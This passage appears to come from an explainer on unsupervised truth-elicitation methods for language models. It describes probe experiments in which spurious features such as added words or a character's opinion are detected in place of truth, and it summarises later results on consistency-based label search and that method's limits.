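The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since a probe could predict her opinion by detecting whether the word "positive" or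 "negative" appeared twice.

Adding more relations would exclude features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate the truth. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet. Those beliefs can also be coherent, so a probe's outputs could satisfy every rule of logic and might still match someone else's opinion.

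### Later attempts to do without labels

Later work has relied less on logical rules. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) score a set of true-or-false labels by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, and search for a set that scores well. Llama models trained on these labels were right 77.0% of the time when judging math solutions and 90.9% when judging claims about common misconceptions, compared with 67.0% and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. Training on the correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%.

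The researchers attribute most of this success to predictability. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the results on misconceptions only moderately worse. On a third task, judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the search without the penalty almost always gave every example the same label. The penalty was useful there mainly because it prevented this.

The method also finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying version of this problem. They tried to use several such methods to sort political statements by factual correctness, but most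 of the methods sorted them by political leaning.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value judgments. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the value judgments, on which the model has no settled answer. None of the methods did this reliably, and their scores for the value judgments were often overconfident. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, only partly solved the problem.
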